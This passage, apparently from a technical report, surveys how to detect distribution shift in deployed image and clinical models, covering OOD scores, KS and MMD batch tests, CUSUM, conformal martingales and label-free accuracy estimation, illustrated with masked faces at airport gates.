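Guglielmo and Masana measured the effect of this choice using ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet. The energy score separated new categories from ordinary ImageNet pictures with an average AUROC of 0.84. When the familiar side also included pictures with a changed appearance, it fell to 0.67. For new categories that closely resemble familiar ones, the energy score's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.83 to 0.66, and that of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.67 to 0.59.

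Both tests used the same new categories, so the whole drop came from familiar objects that scored as strange because they looked different. The scores evidently react to appearance, although the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

Detection also depends on the choice of network. The energy score's AUROC on the standard test was only 0.59 with ConvNeXt-Base, even though this newer network classifies ImageNet pictures more accurately than ResNet-50 does (83.7% against 76.2%). A vendor could therefore ruin the detector by upgrading to a more accurate network.

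### How well the scores detect a change of appearance

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, ran the test that a gate operator would want, in which the altered pictures are the ones to catch. They used a vision transformer and four altered versions of ImageNet. These are the AUROCs for the three scores, with softmax confidence for comparison:

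| Score | Newly collected photographs | AI-generated pictures | Noise, blur and weather | Paintings and sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Softmax | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The scores detect subtle changes little better than chance and obvious changes moderately well. None of the test sets contained masked faces. A mask that hides most of a face is a large change, so the right-hand columns are probably the better guide for masked faces, but this is a guess that an operator should check.

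The difficulty depends partly on which layers the scores are computed from. Gabetni and colleagues compared the layers of the transformer and found that altered and ordinary pictures were easiest to tell apart in the middle ones, roughly the third to the seventh. Early layers mostly represent colours, edges and textures. The last layers specialise in telling categories apart and may discard information that does not help with that, including signs that the light has changed.

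Detection improves greatly once some of the new images are available. Gabetni and colleagues' method, S-PUNA, starts with a set of familiar images and an unlabelled pool that mixes familiar and altered ones. It labels the pool images farthest from the familiar set as altered and the closest as familiar, then extends both groups step by step to their neighbours. It stops when the variety within the altered group begins to shrink, which suggests that familiar images are being added to it. It then trains a classifier on the two groups.

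On the ImageNet tests, S-PUNA reached an average AUROC of 0.98 when half the pool was altered and 0.92 when only 5% was. These figures are not evidence of how well the three scores above work, because S-PUNA learned from a pool that contained altered pictures.

S-PUNA also learns the particular change in its pool. After training on noise, blur and weather effects, it detected the other three kinds of alteration with an average AUROC of only 0.64. A gate trained this way to detect masks might not detect a failing lamp.

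### The argument that these methods answer the wrong questions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the weakness is inherent in these methods. A distance score measures whether an image produces unusual features. Energy and softmax scores measure, roughly, how strongly the model favours one of its answers. Neither kind of score measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on familiar categories does not require it to learn the difference.

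In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so the network's representations of dogs overlapped almost exactly with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar categories with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

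Larger networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet using an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and new images. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets of new images from the familiar ones, so the features lacked some of the information needed. When the information was present, the Mahalanobis distance often obscured it by including irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of new images hurt with others, and nobody can choose the right ones without having seen the new images.

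Scores based on the outputs fail in a different way, because they use the model's uncertainty about the answer to measure how unfamiliar the input is. A familiar photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp leaves the model uncertain between two correct labels. When Li and colleagues used these scores to distinguish such photographs from images of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Averaged over 14 networks, a cut-off that passed 95% of familiar images also passed more than 60% of the new ones.

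They also examined the usual remedies:

- **Ensembles** disagree less as the training data grow, so with enough familiar data they would stop disagreeing even about strange inputs.
- **An extra "anything else" category** helped only when the strange images in training resembled those that came later.
- **Outlier exposure**, which trains the model to be unsure about a collection of odd images, improved the detection of most new categories but lowered accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than ten percentage points. A gate operator should be wary of software trained this way, since it might read masked faces worse.
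- **Larger models** helped slowly. Even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data left more than 5% of the error on a hard test beyond the reach of any score based on its features.

A model of the familiar data can be used to flag improbable images, but even a perfect model isn't enough to detect a change reliably without some idea of what the change will look like. Li and colleagues give a small example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, though only 2 is likely to be new, and the AUROC works out at about 0.86. Under a badly wrong model centred far to the left, larger values are less probable, and the AUROC reaches 0.92, the best possible.

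In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) largely agrees with the critique but adds that a faulty benchmark can make a detector look even worse than it is. While auditing a detector for scanned documents, Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The model had been trained on memos, the supposedly new category, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. In 19 tests without this fault, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and new inputs separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that relied on familiar data alone matched it. This supports Li and colleagues' point that the information needed to tell them apart is often present but hard to find without examples of the new inputs.

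Most of the experiments in the critique involve new categories, so they do not settle how well a score would detect masks. Li and colleagues' advice on changed appearance is more directly relevant. They recommend making the model robust to such changes instead of flagging them, and point out that the two aims conflict, because the less a model's outputs change with the light, the less anyone can learn about the light from them. An undetected change does no harm if the model is robust to it. The danger for operators is a change that reduces accuracy without making the features or outputs look unusual.

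### Scores that rank inputs backwards

An AUROC below 0.5 can have causes other than bad benchmarks. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on models that predict how long cancer patients will survive. They used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. For each of four scanner settings, such as exposure time and slice thickness, they trained models on scans with the more common values, then compared 100 held-out scans with those values to 100 scans with other values.

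Averaged over the four settings, the energy score's AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.45, depending on which outcome the model predicted. Unfamiliar scans tended to be scored as more familiar than the familiar ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.36. With 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar scans, chance alone would typically move the figure by only about 0.04.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the outputs mean. In an ordinary classifier, a large output is evidence for one of the answers. In these models, each output describes the risk over a stretch of time, and because most patients survive the early stretches, training pushes the outputs for those stretches well below zero. On unfamiliar scans, the models predicted higher risks and the outputs rose towards zero. The energy formula gives higher familiarity scores to larger outputs, so it ranked the unfamiliar scans as more familiar than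 the familiar ones.

The researchers' own score, HazardDev, adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the average in the training data. Its average AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.59. Reversing the energy score would have done almost as well, at 0.55 to 0.59, but an operator would need some unfamiliar scans to learn that it needed reversing.

### Judging a score by the errors it catches

Even a perfect mask detector could be of little use at a gate. In an invented example, a flight has 200 travellers, and 180 of them wear masks. The software misreads 36 of the masked faces and none of the unmasked ones, and the agent has time to check 60 passports. Score A ranks every masked face above every unmasked one, but orders the masked faces at random. Score B ranks the 36 misread faces first and orders everyone else at random.

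| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, masked against bare faces | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, misread against correctly read faces | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Misread faces among the 60 checked | 12 | 36 |

An ordinary OOD benchmark would score A higher. With A, the agent would do no better than if it picked masked travellers at random, and it would miss 24 errors.

The mix of faces in the test can hide this weakness. Among masked faces alone, A's AUROC for errors is 0.50. If half the faces had been bare, it would have been 0.78, only because all the errors were among the masked faces. An operator should therefore calculate AUROC separately for masked and bare faces.

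Real scores are less extreme, but how easily they detect a change can still have little to do with how much it harms predictions. Zhao and colleagues tested this for HazardDev across 16 combinations of scanner setting and outcome, and found a rank correlation of only 0.05. They measured harm by the drop in the C-index, the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. A change in exposure time lowered the C-index for overall survival by 0.04, and HazardDev detected it with an AUROC of 0.62. A change in slice thickness lowered the C-index for one form of cancer recurrence by 0.16, but HazardDev's AUROC was only 0.52.

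In driving models too, an obvious change in appearance may do little harm or a lot. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports that models lost about 7% of their driving accuracy when going from dry weather to rain, but 67% when going from night to day. Both changes are obvious on camera, so if a detector raised the same flag for each, the operator couldn't tell which one was more harmful.

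A single score also cannot show what has changed. Jaziri and colleagues prove that very different collections of images can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, common detectors were good at separating strange images from familiar ones but much worse at telling different kinds of strange images apart. Their alternative, DISC, replaces the single score with several measurements taken while a generative model removes noise from the image. With a simpler detector, someone has to look at the flagged images to find out what changed.

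### Where an unfamiliarity score is still useful

These scores are most useful for inputs that have no correct answer. If someone knocks the gate's camera and it photographs the ceiling, the operator wants to know that the picture is strange, and rejecting it can't lose a correct match. The scores can also catch faults that no one thought to include in the image checks, provided that those faults change the features a lot.

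For masks and dim light, a score is worth using only if it catches more errors than a simpler one. The operator can test this on labelled photographs with drawn masks or artificial darkness, counting the errors caught when each score is used to send the same number of travellers to the agent. A good simple score to compare against is the margin between the similarity score and the decision threshold, which takes almost no extra computation. The more elaborate score may not do better, since distance scores usually did worse than plain softmax confidence in Jaeger and colleagues' tests on changed appearance.

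A score that fails this comparison can still help choose which photographs people should label first, since the most unusual ones are likely to include conditions missing from the training data. Its average over hundreds of faces may also reveal a change in travellers as a whole.

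## Raising an alarm from the stream of cases

Pooling many cases can reveal a change that no single image shows, but the number of cases needed depends heavily on what share of them has changed. In Gabetni and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance barely separated AI-generated images from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation. An operator could be almost certain of such a change after 155 images. If only a fifth of the images have changed, the average moves a fifth as far, and reaching the same certainty takes 25 times as many images, nearly 3,900.

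An operator can collect this evidence in batches or add it up case by case. Batch tests can use almost any measurement of an image, while case-by-case methods usually raise the alarm sooner.

### Comparing a recent batch with an old one

Much of the later work on images follows the recipe that Rabanser and colleagues tested in *Failing Loudly*:

1. Take a reference batch from a period when the system worked, and a batch of recent images.
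2. Reduce each image to a small set of numbers.
3. Test whether those numbers have the same distribution in both batches.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance.

For step 2, the simplest choice is to keep the raw pixels, but there are thousands of them and most vary for irrelevant reasons. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it, can reduce each image to 32 numbers. The operator can also use the softmax outputs of the classifier already running.

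For a single number, such as a similarity score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the two batches:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of the batch with a value of z or less. Suppose that 40% of the old scores are at or below 0.8 and 62% of the new ones are, a gap of 0.22. With 100 images in each batch, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 only 5% of the time, so this one would raise an alarm.

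A classifier with ten outputs needs ten such tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. The gap then has to exceed 0.24 to raise an alarm, so a gap of 0.22 no longer does.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the numbers together. It uses a similarity function k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

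MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If nothing has changed, images resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own, so the terms roughly cancel. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, software pools the two batches, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

### How many images a batch test needs

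Rabanser and colleagues simulated many changes to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, such as adding noise, rotating images and removing some of the images in one class. The best method ran separate KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs. With 1,000 recent images it detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 54% for raw pixels. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 51%, and only 21% with 100 images, partly because it uses half of the images for training.

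The size of the change made a large difference to the best method's detection rate:

| Recent images | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

These tests detect visible changes whether or not the changes reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The test detected the change, but accuracy did not suffer. It also found a harmless difference within MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training images lean slightly further right than those in the test images.

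To check for harm, they suggest labelling the recent images that look most clearly new and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This takes few labels, but it can exaggerate the harm if most of the stream has changed less than the selected images.

### Testing again every hour

An operator who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every hour, 14 hours a day, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Correcting for ten outputs does not solve this, because the number of tests grows every hour.

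One remedy is to give each successive test a smaller share of the permitted error. Podkopaev and Ramdas examine a scheme that allows the i-th test a false alarm rate of 6δ/(π²i²), so that the rates add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. If δ is 5%, the hundredth test is allowed a false alarm rate of only three in a million. With 100 images in each batch, the gap needed to trigger the KS test grows from 0.20 at the first test to 0.37 at the hundredth. By the second week, the operator would miss changes that the same test would have caught on the first day.

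### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic gave researchers a real change to test these methods on. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. For each comparison, they drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods, and extended the periods when too few patients came in. They represented each X-ray by 512 autoencoder features and a classifier's outputs for 14 conditions, then compared the two batches using MMD.

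In March 2020 a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage spread quickly, and many patients with other illnesses stayed away. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the conditions, barely changed, so an operator who watched only that figure would have seen no sign that the patients had changed.

A steady average AUROC is weak evidence that the shift was harmless and the alarm needless. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. If every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed decision threshold would flag more healthy people. Averaging can also hide changes in single conditions. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the average measures moved by less than 3%, but the measures for individual conditions were more sensitive. COVID-19 was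 not one of the 14 conditions, so the AUROC did not measure whether the model was useful for the new disease.

An operator who checks a fixed proportion of cases from each group can miss a rise in the error rate, even if every label is correct. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of men and 20% of women (invented figures). The monthly check gives an error rate of 6.5%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.5%, but the check still gives 6.5%. A test on the inputs would show that the sample no longer matched the hospital's patients.

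Detecting smaller changes than COVID-19 took many more images. Kore and colleagues replaced part of the recent batch with X-rays of men. With 500 images per batch, the test did not detect the change even when they had replaced half of them, but with 4,000 it did once they had replaced 40%. At the larger batch size, replacing 5% with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. The researchers could not explain why some groups were so much harder to detect. They also did not correct for repeated testing, so a few alarms in a long series of tests could be due to chance.

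A large hospital group may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. By then, doctors would have used the model on all those patients.

### Adding up the evidence after every case

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 and that needs no full batch. It keeps a running total S, which it updates after each observation x:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1}) + log [f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t)].

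Here f₀(x) is the probability of the observation before the change and f₁(x) is its probability afterwards. Observations that are more likely after the change than before it raise the total S, and the others lower it. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. Before the change the total tends to fall, but the formula resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a year without a change does not leave a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

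The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, give the standard result. If h = ln γ, at least γ cases pass on average between false alarms, and the average detection delay is about

ln γ / D, where D = Σ f₁(x) · log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence each case adds after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that a detector must collect ln γ units of evidence and that each case supplies an average of D. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to the best possible when γ is large. Under his criterion, described in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the best detector has the shortest worst-case delay for a fixed average time between false alarms.

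### A checkpoint with 2,400 travellers an hour

Suppose a row of face recognition gates at an airport handles 2,400 travellers an hour, or 40 a minute. The software normally rejects 0.3% of them. Then everyone puts on a mask, and rejections rise to 5%, as they did for the best algorithms in NIST's test. The operator will accept at most one false alarm per million travellers on average, so the alarm threshold is h = ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8.

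Each rejection adds ln(0.05/0.003) = 2.81 to the total, and each acceptance subtracts 0.048. After the change, the average traveller adds

D = 0.05 × 2.81 − 0.95 × 0.048 = 0.095,

so the alarm takes about 13.8 / 0.095 ≈ 146 travellers, or a little under four minutes. By then the gates have rejected seven or eight people. A single rejection is only 17 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one, but together these observations are about a million times as likely. At a single boarding gate that takes one traveller every ten seconds, 146 travellers would take 24 minutes.

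Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 24 more travellers, or 36 seconds. The guarantee also understates the interval between false alarms when the observed event is rare. In this example, a closer calculation gives an interval of roughly 60 million travellers, so an operator who simulated the detector could safely lower the threshold.

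Now suppose that only a fifth of travellers wear masks. The rejection rate is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 1.24%, four times the normal rate. But the average traveller now lowers the total of the same detector by 0.013, because 1.24% is closer to the old rate than to the 5% it was designed for. Only a chance cluster of rejections can then raise the alarm. A detector designed for 1.24% avoids this problem:

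| Designed for | Actual rejection rate | Average change in S | Travellers before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | +0.095 | 146 | under 4 minutes |
| 5% | 1.24% | −0.013 | roughly 7,000, by chance | about 3 hours |
| 1.24% | 1.24% | +0.008 | about 1,700 | 42 minutes |
| 1.24% | 5% | +0.062 | about 220 | under 6 minutes |

The first detector's total drifts downward whenever fewer than about 30% of travellers wear masks, so it may not raise an alarm for hours. The more sensitive detector catches both changes, and takes only two minutes longer than the first when everyone wears a mask. Designing for the smallest harmful change is therefore usually better. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) formalises this approach, in which the designer picks the least favourable change from a range of possible ones and accepts a longer delay on the others.

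An operator can also run both detectors side by side. Setting each for one false alarm in two million travellers keeps the combined rate at about one in a million and raises the detectors' delays only to about 153 and 1,760 travellers. Xie and colleagues instead propose estimating the new conditions from a window of recent cases and using that estimate in the CUSUM formula. The window has to be long for rare events, since 200 travellers at a rejection rate of 1.24% produce only two or three rejections.

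These calculations assume that rejections are independent. Five in a row set off the first detector, so if the software logs every attempt separately, one traveller who fails five times will trigger it. The operator should count each traveller once.

### CUSUM on other measurements

Rejections supply little evidence per traveller because they are rare. Similarity scores can supply more. If masks lowered the average score by one standard deviation and the scores followed a bell curve, D would be 0.5 and the alarm would take about 28 travellers, or 42 seconds. But scores can also shift without causing errors, so a detector that used them would give more needless alarms.

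When nobody knows what the new distribution will look like, an operator can use a simpler form from factory quality control, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies to images:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k),

where μ₀ is the normal average and k is an allowance for small deviations. A matching formula detects falls. The paper gives half a standard deviation as a common value for k and four standard deviations for the threshold. For independent measurements that follow a bell curve, those settings produce a false alarm about every 168 cases. That is reasonable for a factory that takes a few samples a day, but this checkpoint would have one every four minutes. It needs a much higher threshold.

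An operator can also combine CUSUM with batch comparisons. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) calculated the MMD between the development data and later recordings, then ran a version of CUSUM on the successive values.

### Betting that something has changed

Conformal test martingales need no formula for the distribution before or after the change. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes each one as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the data have changed.

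First, the software gives each case a score for how well it fits the earlier data, and calculates p, the share of cases so far with a lower score (it settles ties at random). If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The gambler then bets, and the outcome multiplies the capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With ε = −1, a badly fitting case with p = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a case with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, and Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance that the capital ever reaches c to 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. CUSUM's guarantee is weaker, since CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

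If the new cases all have p spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, a bet with ε = −1 makes the capital grow by about 29% per case and pass 100 after about 18 cases. However, the same bet leaves only about 1% of the capital after 100 unchanged cases, and the gambler has to win back the loss before the alarm can sound. Vovk and colleagues solve this by measuring how far the capital has risen since its lowest point, as CUSUM does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average interval between false alarms.

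They tested the method on models trained to predict the quality of white wines and then given red ones. With a score based on the distance to the nearest training example, which needs no labels, the median delay before an alarm was about 29 wines. With scores based on prediction errors, the median delay ranged from about 55 wines to more than 700, depending on the model and on how they measured the error.

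Another weakness is that new cases join the data used for comparison. In some of the wine tests, the capital stopped growing after a while because red wines no longer looked unusual. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such tests consistently detected only sharp changes. When the change was slow, the capital behaved much the same whether or not the drift was harmful.

Recent methods compare each case with a fixed reference set instead, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) does. This stops the contamination, but a finite reference set never matches the true distribution exactly, and a gambler could profit from the mismatch even if nothing had changed. The paper's method accounts for this by calculating the exact odds of the next case's rank within the reference set, given the ranks of the cases before it. Another fixed-reference method, the conditional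 conformal test martingale, applies a penalty to every bet. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, a standard version of the penalty cancels any change that moves the average p by less than about 0.043, no matter how long the monitor runs. With 100 images, the limit is about 0.14.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep this penalty and also reduce the losses during quiet periods. They divide the starting capital among many gamblers. Each holds cash until its turn, and one starts betting at each new case, so whoever starts just after the change has lost nothing. In a test on ImageNet pictures, the method monitored the entropy of a classifier's outputs. After 8,000 clean images, it detected heavy distortion after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with the same penalty. At 40 travellers a minute, detection would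 take about one minute instead of six.

Liu and colleagues prove that any detector with a lifetime guarantee must take longer to detect a change the later it comes, though the delay need only grow with the logarithm of the time that has passed. An airport that plans to run its gates for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm may therefore prefer CUSUM.

### Tracking the error rate itself

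None of these methods can tell a harmful change from a harmless one unless the measurement it monitors reflects errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the errors directly, using labelled cases. They calculate an upper limit U for the error rate before deployment and a lower limit L_t for the error rate since, and raise an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. They calculate L_t in such a way that it remains valid however often the operator looks at it. If the average error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses.

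Experiments with distorted handwritten digits showed how the method differs from a test of appearance. Moving the digit within the frame looked like the mildest change to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently raised an alarm. Blur and zigzag lines did less harm. When fog was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, only the thickest of three levels consistently raised an alarm.

Uncertainty about the baseline error rate adds to the tolerance. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. With that margin, if an operator measured an error rate of 2% and set a tolerance of five points, the alarm would sound only on proof that errors exceeded 9.5%, instead of the intended 7%. Collecting more labelled cases before deployment reduces this margin.

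According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the detection delay is also shorter when the model's error rate rises more. The main obstacle to fast detection is getting labels, since a hospital that waits two weeks to learn each outcome will detect every change two weeks later.

### Seasons and slow changes

Every method in this section depends on what the operator counts as normal. Suppose low winter sun raises the checkpoint's rejection rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, which the operator considers tolerable. The detector designed for 1.24% would then raise an alarm about once every 36,000 travellers, or roughly once a day, and staff might learn to ignore it.

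A reference built from a whole year of images may not help a batch test, because a January batch contains only winter images and will differ from the yearly mixture even in an ordinary January. Comparing the batch with the previous January works better if the cameras and software are the same. Light can also change over a day, so an outdoor site may need separate references for morning and evening. Kore and colleagues say that hospitals should consider seasonal effects when designing a monitor, but they did not test a remedy.

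Updating the reference every month would remove most seasonal alarms, but it can hide slow changes. Suppose the share of travellers in masks rises by two percentage points a month. If a test compares each month with the one two months earlier, as Kore and colleagues' did, the difference is only four points each time. After a year the share has risen by 24 points, perhaps without an alarm. An operator can use a recent reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one, from the period when somebody last measured accuracy, to detect slow ones.

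### When rejections do not rise

A detector that counts rejections can miss the rise in false matches that Ngan and colleagues found when both photographs showed a mask.

Suppose the checkpoint compares travellers with photographs taken at check-in, and one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor. If masks in both pictures raise the false match rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the gates accept 100 times as many impostors. But the gates still reject 99.9% of impostors, so the overall rejection rate falls by only about one in a million. If the rejection rate for genuine travellers rises to just 1.5% at the same time, the total of the detector designed for 5% will drift downward.

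Measuring false matches takes deliberate tests, but the operator can detect when masks in both photographs create the conditions for them. If software checks each photograph for a mask, CUSUM can monitor the share of pairs in which both have one. If that share jumped from 1% to 90%, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about four travellers.

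## Estimating current accuracy when labels are missing or late

After an alarm, an operator knows that something about the inputs has changed, but not how many of the system's answers are now wrong. When labels are late or missing, several methods can estimate the error rate from labelled cases collected before the change and unlabelled cases collected after it. They all assume something about the change that these data cannot confirm.

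### Two airports with the same photographs

Suppose gates at two airports receive the same pairs of photographs, most of which include a masked face. At the first airport, every accepted pair shows one person, but at the second, 5% of accepted pairs show an impostor who resembles the passport holder from the nose up. Both gates produce the same scores, so any estimate of accuracy based only on the images and scores will be the same at both airports and wrong for at least one of them.

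*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, unless assumptions about the shift also determine p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, for that data. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier for the new conditions.

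A model can become less accurate even when the distribution of its inputs stays the same. In one such example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a random share β of the correct answers changes, so a model that was always right is now right with probability 1 − β. No test on the inputs can detect this drop.

The covariate shift assumption rules this out, because it keeps p(y|x) the same. But it helps only where the old data contain inputs like the new ones. If nobody wore a mask in the old data, those data don't determine p(y|x) for masked faces, so assuming it hasn't changed doesn't help. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) makes this point in an impossibility proof, which notes that the assumption doesn't constrain the labels of inputs outside the old data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes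 a stronger result. Even when covariate shift holds and the old and new inputs are hard for the type of classifier in use to tell apart, the error of a learned classifier can still exceed 50%.

A system cannot avoid the problem by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, a system can guarantee that these sets contain the right answer for every class only by adding answers that may be wrong.

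The choice of assumption can even determine whether accuracy seems to have risen or fallen. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and a blood test is high in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that classifies patients with high results as ill and all others as healthy is wrong 20% of the time. Now suppose the share of high results rises from 60% to 84%.

- **If this is covariate shift**, each result means what it did before. A high result is misleading 25% of the time and a low one 12.5%, so the error rate is 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%.
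- **If this is label shift**, more patients are ill but the illness looks the same. The share of ill patients must be 90%, so the error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves. No method can be right in both cases, so an operator needs to know something about the clinic to choose between them.

### Counting the cases above a confidence threshold

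The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which works only if the model is still calibrated after the change. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which corrects for miscalibration on the old data:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled old cases. Suppose it gets 50 of 1,000 wrong.
2. Find the confidence value t that exactly 50 of those cases fall below, say 0.62.
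3. Count how many new cases fall below t. If 180 of 1,000 do, the estimated error rate is 18%.

Some right answers fall below t and some wrong ones lie above it, and on the old data these two groups are equally large. ATC assumes they stay equally large on the new data. If masks cause many confident mistakes, wrong answers above t will outnumber right ones below it, and ATC will overstate accuracy.

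Garg and colleagues compared methods on many shifted datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. ATC here uses entropy as its confidence score.

| New data | Average confidence | Reweighting | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 11.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
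| ImageNet, distorted | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite pictures | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, and an estimate within three or four points would be good enough to detect a harmful shift at many sites. But even ATC was off by 11 to 18 points in the last two rows, where classifiers had to identify new varieties of a category they had learned, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. ATC's error for a gate whose training data contained no masks may be closer to these rows than to those for distorted pictures, because masked faces also lie outside the training data.

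An operator who has labelled examples of several earlier shifts can fit a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from the drop in average confidence. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes the need for such examples as a major drawback. The line may also fail on a new kind of shift. Garg and colleagues fitted one on familiar kinds of animal and applied it to unfamiliar kinds. This reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any fitting.

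ATC and disagreement were designed mainly for independent cases. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) found that both overstated accuracy by a wide margin on two real datasets whose cases form a network, such as products linked to related products.

### Reweighting old labelled cases

If covariate shift holds and the old data include every kind of new input, an operator can estimate accuracy by giving more weight to the old cases that have become common:

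error_now = average over old cases of w(x) · [1 if wrong, 0 if right],

where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

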